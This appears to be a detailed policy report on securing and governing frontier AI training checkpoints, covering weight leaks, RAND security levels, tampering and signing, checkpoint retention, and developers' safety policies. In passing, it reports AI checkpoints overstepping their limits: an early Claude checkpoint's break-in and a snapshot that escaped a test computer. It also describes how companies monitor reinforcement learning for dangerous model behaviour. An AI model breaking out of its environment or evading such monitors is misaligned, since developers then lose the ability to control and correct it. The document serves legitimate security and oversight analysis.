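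An earlier sign came on 23 November 2022, when a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude and argumentative Bing chat mode. Willison (2023) drew attention to the post three months later in *Items tagged bing*. Around that time, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may have been true when the testing began, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that an early GPT-4 had been involved. It remains unclear whether the user who complained was talking to that model.

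The denial also affected how people judged Kokotajlo's claim. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it his only specific complaint, noted Microsoft's denial and predicted that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. A copy of the article on the NZ Herald website includes the denial but not the later confirmation, so someone who found only that copy would think the facts were still in dispute.

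The independent members of OpenAI's board weren't properly informed of Microsoft's test either. They heard about it informally, according to a book by the journalist Keach Hagey that Business Today summarises in *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025). The test was one of several matters that damaged their trust in Sam Altman, the chief executive, before the board briefly removed him in November 2023.

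Microsoft could use an unfinished model in a public product without breaking the rules. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft revealed that its public Bing preview had been running an early version for five weeks, GeekWire reported. Microsoft says that a predecessor of the safety board had approved that use. The Indian test may have escaped review because it was small and Microsoft regarded it as an experiment, but this is a guess. Unless a rule on "release" or "deployment" also covers limited tests, a company can decide to run one without review.

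### What the absence of known thefts is worth

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of an intermediate checkpoint from a frontier developer. Some trade-secret disputes and security breaches may have involved one without attracting much attention, so even this statement is uncertain. It is also weak evidence that the checkpoints are secure. The way the five known cases became public helps to explain why:

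| Case | Who first made it public | Time until it was public |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights | The person who posted them | Immediate |
| Mistral weights | The person who posted them | Immediate |
| Use of Mythos Preview | An anonymous source, through Bloomberg | 2 weeks |
| Alleged sabotage at ByteDance | Social media users | About 3 months |
| GPT-4 test in India | A former OpenAI employee, through the *New York Times* | At least 17 months |

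In each of these cases, someone other than the developer told the public first. The leaks of weights became public immediately because the leakers wanted other people to have the files. A thief working for a competitor or a government would want to keep the theft secret, so a public list will undercount such thefts.

Checkpoint theft can be hard to detect because copying a file leaves the original in place. Jobs also read checkpoints so routinely that one extra load or transfer might not stand out. Developers can take a long time to find even serious events in their own records, as Anthropic did with the January break-in by an early Claude checkpoint.

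Outsiders might not recognise a stolen checkpoint either. Users connected the leaked Mistral model with its developer partly through its prompt format. A checkpoint from before post-training usually has no distinctive prompt format, and few people outside the company have seen its answers. If a thief trained it further and put it into a product, outsiders would find it even harder to identify where it came from.

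A developer that detects a theft may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers, helping other attackers or inviting lawsuits. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents to an authority, but those reports may not be public. Former employees have sometimes disclosed incidents themselves. In 2024, Kokotajlo and a former colleague, William Saunders, cited a major security breach at OpenAI in 2023, according to Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount*.

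A simple calculation shows how much detection and disclosure matter. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the public record, that a theft has happened, and $d$ the probability that the public would know about it if it had. Without any public report, and leaving aside false reports, the probability of a theft becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose the prior probability of a theft, $p$, is 10%, developers detect 40% of thefts, and half of the detected thefts become public. The probability that a theft becomes public, $d$, is then 20%, and the absence of a report lowers the probability of a theft only from 10% to 8.2%. If $d$ were 90%, the probability would fall to 1.1%. These numbers are invented, but a $d$ of 20% is a reasonable picture of weights that someone steals for private use, and 90% of weights that someone posts openly. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence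 that nobody has widely published a recent frontier checkpoint, but it does little to rule out that someone has stolen one.

AI companies are bad at keeping secrets, which is the best argument for giving more weight to the lack of reported thefts. Axios, for example, has many anonymous sources at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that discovered a major theft would probably have to tell many of its staff, so the news might well reach the press eventually. This argument applies only to thefts that have been detected.

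There may also be fewer opportunities to leak intermediate checkpoints. All five known cases involved people or organisations with some legitimate access: a customer's employee, a contractor, an intern, a business partner and, in Meta's case, probably an approved researcher. This is a small sample, and outside hackers may be better at avoiding attention. But if insiders and partners are the main source of leaks, intermediate checkpoints have been safer partly because few outsiders receive the weights. That protection shrinks when a developer sends weights to another company during training, as Cursor did with Fireworks AI.

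## Security analysis of stored weights and the dispute over deleting or keeping them

A developer has to plan for attackers it has never dealt with, as well as for insiders and partners. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), was the first full analysis of how to do this, and later work mostly builds on it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre by military force.

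### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. It then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop one class and all the weaker ones:

| Level | Attack it should stop | One of its rules for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Log every access |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
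| SL3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's support, a year, up to $10 million | Limit outgoing data with hardware |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with a state's top priority, years, up to $1 billion | Cut the network off completely, or use devices that cannot output weights |

In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was impossible to achieve with existing technology and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

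One of the 38 routes RAND lists is through additional, less secure copies, and its examples include forgotten "training checkpoints and other files left over from training". The experts estimated that a single operation using this route against an ordinary technology company with basic security would have a 20–40% chance of success for amateurs, 40–60% for criminal groups and insiders, and over 80% for the two strongest classes of attacker. These estimates cover stray copies of any sensitive data, and frontier developers should be better protected than the company in this scenario. By these estimates, forgotten copies are still one of the few routes open even to weak attackers.

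Staff and automated jobs use many intermediate checkpoints every day, so forgotten files are only part of the problem. RAND limits its analysis to models that are critical to secure, and suggests that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. Most checkpoints never get an assessment of their own, so this default would cover nearly all checkpoints from a frontier run.

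### Fewer places and fewer people

RAND's main advice on copies is to bring them together in a small number of monitored systems. At SL2, a developer must either prevent stray copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, it can keep separate copies for training, research and serving customers, but researchers can't make more at will.

The chance that stored weights are stolen depends more on how many places hold them than on how many files there are. Suppose 30 researchers each keep a copy on a separate machine, and each machine has a 1% chance of being broken into each year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 26% a year. A developer with 59 daily saves in one folder on one equally secure system faces a 1% chance, because one break-in exposes them all. Deleting 58 of the saves would reduce what a thief gets but leave the chance of theft at 1%.

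The experts agreed much less about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise at SL3 sets different limits for different kinds of access. Up to 100 people could run any code they like on the weights if the system strictly limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work without that limit in a room with no outside connections, and 20 could make full copies. Everyone else would use approved functions, such as sending the model text and getting text back.

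SL3 also bars any outside service from accessing the weights. Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks AI, which rebuilt the full model throughout training, would break that rule no matter how good Fireworks AI's security was.

### Training clusters and serving systems as targets

When a company serves a finished model, the weights stay fixed, customers only send and receive text, and nobody needs to read the weights directly. In a training cluster, the weights change at every step, thousands of GPUs read and write them, and automated jobs load saved copies to resume training or to test or convert the model. Engineers also keep changing the code, which depends on large public software libraries. RAND cites a 2022 attack that put a malicious component into a preliminary version of PyTorch, and it doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review.

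Checkpoints are harder to secure because they are written so quickly. A full save of a 405-billion-weight model is 5.7 TB, so a developer that saves every five minutes writes an average of 19 GB a second. At SL4, RAND recommends that hardware cap the data leaving the protected area at a small share of the weights' size, such as 5% a year. For this model, that is about 40 GB a year, or 1.3 kilobytes a second. Checkpoints could not be saved under such a cap, so their storage has to be inside the protected area. OpenAI writes checkpoints locally and then copies them to Microsoft's cloud storage, which would satisfy SL4 only if the cloud storage were also inside the protected area.

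In another respect, training is easier to protect than serving, because little besides measurements and logs has to leave the cluster during pre-training. An output limit of 1.3 kilobytes a second allows about 320 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes per token. That would support perhaps ten simultaneous conversations, too few for a popular product. The experts disagreed sharply about output limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different settings in mind.

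RAND's SL5 reflects this difference by putting training on a completely isolated network and serving on special tamper-proof devices that can run a model but not release its weights. RAND wasn't aware of any existing device of this kind. Later stages of training are harder to isolate than pre-training, because reinforcement learning may involve tasks that need websites or outside software.

Output limits also assume that a thief has to take the whole model, which may not be true if the thief already has an old checkpoint. A trillion-weight model takes up 2 TB at 2 bytes per weight, so a 5% limit would let out 100 GB a year, and stealing the full model would take 20 years. But Cursor's updates from one training step to the next were only a few gigabytes each, which a thief could extract in a few weeks. Differences build up over many steps, so a thief with a much older copy would need more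 data, but someone who takes an old checkpoint from a badly protected server may still need far less than the full model to get close to the new one.

### The 2026 draft standard for the highest level

RAND's report was never meant as a standard, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since turned its top level, SL5, into draft engineering rules in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that works with security staff from the main AI companies and wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The first draft deals mainly with things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal as the task force.

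Its central idea is the "weight enclave", an isolated part of an already isolated network. Any training, serving, fine-tuning or research on a model's internals that needs direct access to the weights takes place there. An enclave runs only tested and signed code, and nobody can program interactively inside it. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

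This would be a big change for developers that train across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites could exchange reinforcement-learning updates once a day on physical media, rather than after every step as Cursor did.

The draft has no separate rule for checkpoints. Its protections apply to "covered models", those that pass a capability threshold chosen by the developer, and lower-risk models may run outside the enclaves. The developer therefore decides when a checkpoint becomes covered. A developer that waits for the final model's capability review may already have left months of nearly finished versions outside. A run that the developer expects to cross the threshold should be in an enclave from the start, because moving it midway would leave the earlier checkpoints outside.

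The draft would also require chips to decrypt the weights only internally and encrypt them again before any other part of the machine could read them. Each piece of a checkpoint would then already be encrypted when it reached ordinary memory. Current commercial chips don't fully meet this requirement. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, memory protection still depends partly on the machine's main processor.

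### Theft and tampering

RAND covers only theft and treats protecting a model from improper changes, or its integrity, as a separate goal. A thief can run the stolen model, but the developer's own copy still works as before. If someone tampers with that copy, the developer may itself deploy the altered model and give it access to the developer's code and data. Encryption and limits on outgoing data protect well against theft but do little to stop tampering by a person or program with permission to write to the model file.

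An attacker who can write to shared storage could exploit automatic restarts by altering the latest checkpoint and waiting for a hardware failure, after which the training system would load the altered file without anyone looking at it. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the average wait would be about three hours. Later checkpoints might inherit the change, or further training might gradually remove it.

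Restricting write access to checkpoints helps a lot and takes little effort, since evaluation and conversion jobs only need to read them. A developer can also use storage that prevents anyone from overwriting a finished file.

A digital signature can reveal changes that these restrictions fail to prevent. The training system hashes each file as it saves it and signs the hash with a secret key. Before loading the file, another program hashes it again and checks the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) applies this approach to machine-learning files, aiming to build tamper-proof records about them. The extra work is small. If 2,048 machines share a 5.7 TB checkpoint evenly, each hashes 2.8 GB, which takes an ordinary processor a few seconds.

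Final weights are simpler to check than checkpoints. A developer can keep one approved hash and treat any mismatch as a warning, much as RAND recommends comparing security software with a protected reference copy. Training produces a new, legitimate hash every few minutes, so the developer instead needs a chain of records, each identifying the previous checkpoint, the data and code used since then, and any change of settings. A merged model's record must list all of its parent checkpoints. Converted and quantised copies need their own entries because their hashes differ from the original's.

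A signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If an attacker has altered the training code or data, the system will sign the bad checkpoint like any other. Thiergart and colleagues therefore include integrity among their objectives and require two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights. They also require developers to screen outside data for attacks, though they accept that the best current methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker. After such an attack, the lineage record and earlier checkpoints may be the only way to find out what happened.

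### What deletion achieves

Deleting every copy of a checkpoint prevents anyone from stealing it later. Deletion improves security most when it removes copies from separate, weakly protected places, as the example of the 30 researchers shows. It also shortens the time during which a copy can be stolen. If the risk of theft is a steady 1% a year, a copy kept for ten years has nearly a 10% chance of being stolen.

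A series of checkpoints also contains more information than a single model. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to the methods behind AI progress and lists 44 ways they can leak. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. According to the report, weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A thief with many checkpoints and their optimizer states could probably learn more, such as when the learning rate fell or when the developer merged models.

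The danger from a stolen checkpoint may decline as the checkpoint ages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, someone could reproduce a two-year-old model's performance with an eighth of the original compute, so stealing the old weights would save much less. The security argument for deletion is therefore strongest in the first year or two, which is also when an investigator is most likely to need the checkpoint. But the model remains just as capable of harm, and a thief with little money could still value a free copy.

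Deleting the main file may also leave copies elsewhere, because a checkpoint may have been converted for testing, sent to a second data centre or included in a backup. RAND cites several companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. Encrypting each checkpoint with its own key and later destroying the key is more reliable, because it makes every encrypted copy useless at once. This doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

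### What only a saved checkpoint can show

Daily checkpoints can help a developer find out when its model began to behave badly in a particular situation. With 59 of them, the developer can test the middle one, discard the half of the run that can't contain the change, and repeat. Six tests are enough to narrow the change down to a single day, provided that the behaviour persisted once it appeared. The developer can then check that day's records for new data, a code change or an unauthorised edit. If it has kept only one checkpoint per training stage, it can find the stage but not the day, and a stage may last for weeks.

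Saved checkpoints can also support claims about how a developer trained a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a method for settling disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads the checkpoint from step $t$, repeats the next $k$ steps, and compares the resulting weights $W'_{t+k}$ with the saved ones:

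$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is needed because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors make two honest runs diverge. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a believable training history for them.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) extended the idea to rules on large training runs, including international ones. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they held in memory. The developer would keep enough information to show inspectors which training run had produced those weights. Inspectors would also track where the chips were, so that nobody could train on undeclared ones.

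Inspectors could check a training run by repeating only part of it. A 54-day run with hourly saves has 1,296 segments. If the developer lied about 10% of them, an inspector who repeated 29 segments chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one false one, using about 2% of the original compute. The inspector would need the checkpoints at both ends of each segment, with the optimizer state at the start. An archive of weights alone would be enough for most research but not for this kind of inspection.

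The method isn't yet secure against determined cheating. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), including several of the method's inventors, showed that a dishonest trainer can exploit the tolerance to produce a false history that passes the check. They argued that a provably robust version would need a better understanding of how training works. Verification is therefore a weaker reason to keep complete checkpoints than tracing faults, which already works, but it is still a reason to keep some now, since nobody can recreate them later.

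### Keeping a few copies offline

A compromise is to keep a small selection of checkpoints, disconnected from any network and listed in a register. Storage is not an obstacle, because the weights alone from 59 daily saves of the 405-billion-weight model take up 48 TB and fit on three current tape cartridges. Complete checkpoints for the 29 hours in the example above would need up to 330 TB.

Someone has to choose which checkpoints to keep before knowing what questions will come up, and a developer left to choose freely could keep the ones that make it look best. A fixed rule would reduce this problem, for example by requiring the developer to keep one checkpoint a day, every snapshot that staff used, and any version involved in an incident. For verification, the developer could send an inspector the hash of each save as it is made, and the inspector could pick at random which saves to keep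 before the developer deletes the rest. The hashes of all 1,296 saves would take up about 41 kilobytes.

Offline storage has risks of theft and data loss. A tape cartridge is small enough to carry out of a building, and one holds about 22 copies of this model's weights. Encryption protects a lost cartridge only if the key is kept elsewhere. At SL5, RAND also forbids any backup method of key recovery, so losing the key means losing the data. That rule suits a copy the developer can replace, but it is a poor fit for an archive meant to last for years. If the key were split so that, for instance, any three of five people could reconstruct it, no one person could open the archive, and the remaining three could still open it after two had left the company.

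Long-established inventory rules in other fields differ in how they treat unfinished material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on material control and accounting, in Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover nuclear material that is still being processed as well as finished products. Operators periodically check their stock against their records, and an unexplained shortage can reveal a theft. The US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins, in section 73.17 of Title 42, require an accurate inventory of each "select agent" in long-term storage, such as a freezer, but not a running count of cultures in current use. A register of archived checkpoints would resemble the pathogen rule, while one that covered every save in a training run would be closer to the nuclear rule. Both comparisons are limited because copying weights leaves nothing missing, though pathogens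 are the better match, since someone can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. A register of weights can show which copies are authorised and who is responsible for them, but a developer needs access logs and limits on outgoing data to detect unauthorised copies.

Most of the burden of this arrangement would fall on researchers. Evaluation jobs on ByteDance's platform loaded checkpoints more than a hundred times a day, which would be impossible if two people had to fetch a tape each time. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping recent checkpoints online in the protected area and moving them offline when demand drops. Researchers would then have to make a formal request and wait before starting later studies. A study that involves fine-tuning each checkpoint many times, like the o3 study of reward-seeking, would need many GPUs inside the protected area.

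Output limits affect research differently depending on what the researcher measures. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out 1 GB a month, or about 250 million tokens of text, which is more than enough for most studies of behaviour. Studying a model's internal activity produces far more data. The largest Llama 3 has 126 layers and calculates 16,384 numbers per token in each, or about 4 MB per token. The monthly allowance would therefore cover about 240 tokens, the length of a long paragraph. Researchers would have to analyse internal activity inside the protected area and take out only the results.

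The enclave rules of Thiergart and colleagues would slow even that, because all code must be tested and signed before it runs, and exploratory research often means changing a few lines and running them again. Outside researchers would also need clearance or a trusted employee to run their code. These restrictions seem worthwhile for a model with serious offensive abilities, but they are hard to justify for an early checkpoint that is weaker than models anyone can already download. A developer could keep such a checkpoint on ordinary research servers unless it reveals valuable methods or would help a thief reconstruct a later version.

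## What developers' policies promise and whom they make responsible

Developers are free to ignore the advice in RAND's levels and the draft SL5 standard. Their own commitments are in their safety policies. The main ones include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In each, the company names dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and what protections it will add. The companies first wrote these policies voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate framework for its new legal duties, but it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

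### Triggers, protections and decision-makers

The policies differ most in what prompts a review:

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 and April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a review | The calendar (every 3–6 months), or a model much more capable or risky than those already analysed | A planned deployment, including some agents for internal use only | A release or large internal rollout, once a model reaches certain capability levels |
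| When protections apply | At a capability level | Before deployment at "High" capability, during development at "Critical" | Before a model reaches a critical capability level |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not stated | Covered at "Critical", as part of development | Covered by protections that are part of normal development |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

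From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements in post-training. The current version, 3.4, has neither trigger and doesn't mention training checkpoints. The word "checkpoint" appears only in the change log, where it refers to a level of autonomous ability that prompts further tests.

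Anthropic's protections depend on what a model can do, so in principle they apply to a checkpoint as soon as it has the relevant ability, whether or not Anthropic releases it. But the company now promises less than it did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. These recommendations include security at roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts.

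OpenAI's risk framework has two main capability levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a model with High capability needs safeguards before deployment, while one with Critical capability needs them during development. The requirement for Critical models covers every checkpoint, because all checkpoints are part of development.

OpenAI had to act on that rule after judging on 7 August 2026 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have Critical cybersecurity skills (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It applied its strictest security controls to all work with Astra and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they could meet the new standard. Separately, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face. When it published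 its account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI also introduced a system to monitor reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for all models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

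This is probably the most useful arrangement for intermediate checkpoints in the three companies' published plans, because the monitoring applies to a type of work and so covers each new checkpoint in that work without anyone having to assess it first. An hour is still a long time for an agent with strong hacking skills, so much depends on how well the model is isolated. OpenAI announced these measures outside the Preparedness Framework and planned to revise the framework to include them.

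Anthropic has taken similar steps outside its own policy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused riskier reinforcement-learning tasks on pre-release models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. It designed the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Anthropic was also adding controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

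Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has required a safety case for models that reach certain capability levels, both before a release and before a large internal rollout (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A safety case is a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some protections before a model reaches those levels. A checkpoint opened to the whole company would presumably count as a large rollout, but one used by a dozen researchers might not.

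### Who can overrule whom

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. The Trust can demand an outside review of a report. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures.

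The policy is much vaguer about individual snapshots. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions on development and deployment, but the policy doesn't define the term. According to Anthropic, research leadership approved the first use of Mythos Preview in agents after the 24-hour review. The policy doesn't make clear who would have been responsible if that decision had gone badly wrong.

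OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can reject the advice, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. At Google DeepMind, a designated internal body must approve the safety case before a broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, praises the stronger security standard in the April 2026 update but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

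### Which internal models Anthropic's risk reports cover

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses its models and explains why it considers their risks acceptable. The report covers all models in public use on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers an internally used model only if Anthropic has decided the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. The relevant risks are misalignment in high-stakes work and automated research. At a minimum, Anthropic must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

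Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses risks of this kind well beyond those it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for making that decision. Suppose Anthropic doesn't decide until its next regular report, and reports cover six months each and come out 30 days after their coverage dates. A model that staff start using the day after one coverage date would go about seven months before appearing in a public report.

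If staff use a snapshot for six weeks before a better version replaces it, the snapshot may not be in use on the coverage date of either the previous report or the next one. Anthropic must look back on decisions it made between reports to start using in-scope models internally, but it could do so with a single account of the model, without describing each snapshot.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, published a risk report in which the most capable model covered was Claude Opus 4.6, and gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. At the time, the policy required risk reports to cover internal models that Anthropic had determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Some readers asked whether the report should have included Mythos Preview.

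Anthropic had reason to suspect greater risk, since the model's rapid improvement in training had prompted the 24-hour review, but that review had found nothing that ruled out internal use. A company trying to keep the model out of the report could also have opened it to staff a day later. The omission probably complied with the wording of the policy, because the requirement depended on what Anthropic had already concluded. Outsiders could not check that conclusion or whether staff got access before or after the report came out.

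The coverage date, which Anthropic added in July, makes such an omission easier to defend. The company can now choose a date before staff began using the model and mention the model only if it wants to.

The reports are still valuable. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the model's development. It didn't consider the errors a significant danger at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but said the same standard of care would be inadequate for much more capable models. The August report covered Model 2 and another unreleased model, Model 1, which was similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't expect to use Model 1 widely even internally, thezvi notes. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low"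 to "low", Axios reported.

The same report revealed that contractors had 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while the filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. Developers often give contractors and testers access to unfinished models, so a safeguard that applies only to the public product can fail to cover the people who use intermediate checkpoints.

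### Access to weights and the promise to preserve them

The most detailed public description of Anthropic's controls on weights is a set of non-binding plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. Under these plans, nobody would have standing, high-level access to weights. An employee who needed them would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. The employee would then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Researchers would normally use tools that don't expose the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait, so that any attempt to open them would reveal an intruder. Its February 2026 risk report has a separate appendix on weight security.

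The plans refer to "model weights" without limiting the term to released models, so it most naturally includes intermediate checkpoints. A person can ask for approval before opening a checkpoint, but this would be impractical for automated jobs that load checkpoints many times a day. Checkpoint security therefore depends heavily on what those jobs are allowed to do and who can change their code, and the access rule for weights doesn't cover either in detail. Anthropic separately plans to require code review and proof of where software packages came from.

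Anthropic's policy is weaker on insiders. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. ASL-3 is the set of protections it has promised to maintain or improve for models that could help non-experts make biological weapons. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of stealing the model, and that a large number of people were more likely to gain unrestricted use by getting around the public model's safeguards than through a theft. This argument is less convincing for intermediate checkpoints than for biological misuse by amateurs, where it was reasonable, because staff and partners can reach checkpoints long before the public can. All five of the known cases from 2022 to 2026 involved people or organisations with some legitimate access. Anthropic seems to accept that the threat grows with a model's abilities,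 since it recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research guard against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive.

Anthropic also used the word "model" in its November 2025 promise to preserve weights, without saying what happens to different versions of a model. The promise extends to later models with significant internal use, so it should cover Model 2. For Mythos Preview, the promise could cover every snapshot that many employees used, or only the final one.

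The broader reading would require little storage. Ten snapshots of a model with a trillion weights would take up about 20 TB, far less than a month of ordinary saves in a large run. Anthropic made the promise partly because retiring models makes them harder to study, and that reason applies at least as strongly to a snapshot that escaped from a test computer as to an ordinary old product. The main argument for the narrower reading is security. Neither reading covers the many checkpoints that nobody used.

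### The case for reviewing only at thresholds

A developer has good reasons not to give every checkpoint a full review. Most checkpoints are never used, so testing them wouldn't affect any decision. Full tests also take weeks. If each took 20 business days, one team would need more than four and a half years to review 59 daily checkpoints one after another. Neighbouring checkpoints usually differ so little that the results for one are a good guide to the next. Under the Chinchilla formula, the entire second half of pre-training lowers a very large model's predicted loss by only about 1%.

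Reviewing more often can also make each review worse. Anthropic originally had to test at least every three months. It found that this pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late, so it extended the interval to six months. Some of its tests that year also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and more time could have helped to fix that.

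The weakness of this approach is that a model can change a lot between thresholds. Take Anthropic's former rule of a review at every fourfold increase in compute. If $C_0$ is the compute behind the last model reviewed and $C$ is the total for a new one, the number of reviews that the rule requires is

$$\left\lfloor \log_4 \frac{C}{C_0} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a new model with ten times the compute, this gives a single review, 40% of the way through. No increase in compute would then prompt a review during the remaining 60%, when mid-training and the cooldown take place. Olmo 3's maths score more than doubled in less than 2% of its training, close to the end. A review at 40% would have missed that completely.

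Developers can compensate with a safety margin, as Anthropic did in its first policy. Its tests were meant to give enough warning that a model trained with six times as much compute would still be acceptable. In 2024 the company admitted that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to show this. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but expected that it might need proper predictions later. The sharp improvement in Mythos Preview came less than two years afterwards.

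Fixed intervals between reviews have a related problem. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At double the speed, a six-month gap between reviews allows as much progress as a year did before.

Early internal use is the stronger objection to tying review to release. A review triggered by release comes too late for a snapshot that has been running in the company's own agents for weeks, and the most severe incidents with Mythos Preview happened in that period. The argument that most checkpoints are never used doesn't apply to snapshots used this way.

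The case for thresholds is therefore a convincing reason not to test every snapshot in full, but it doesn't justify delaying tests until release. A developer could run cheap automated tests throughout training, as Cursor does, and review a snapshot more deeply before it first gets access to company systems or leaves the research team. First access is also easier to verify than a capability level, because access logs record the date and no one has to judge it. The developer would still need to monitor use afterwards, because a short review can't find rare behaviour.

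### Amodei's measures and proposed law

In November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies have to slow down enough to develop AI safely, though he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He announced several measures at Anthropic, two of which directly affect intermediate checkpoints.

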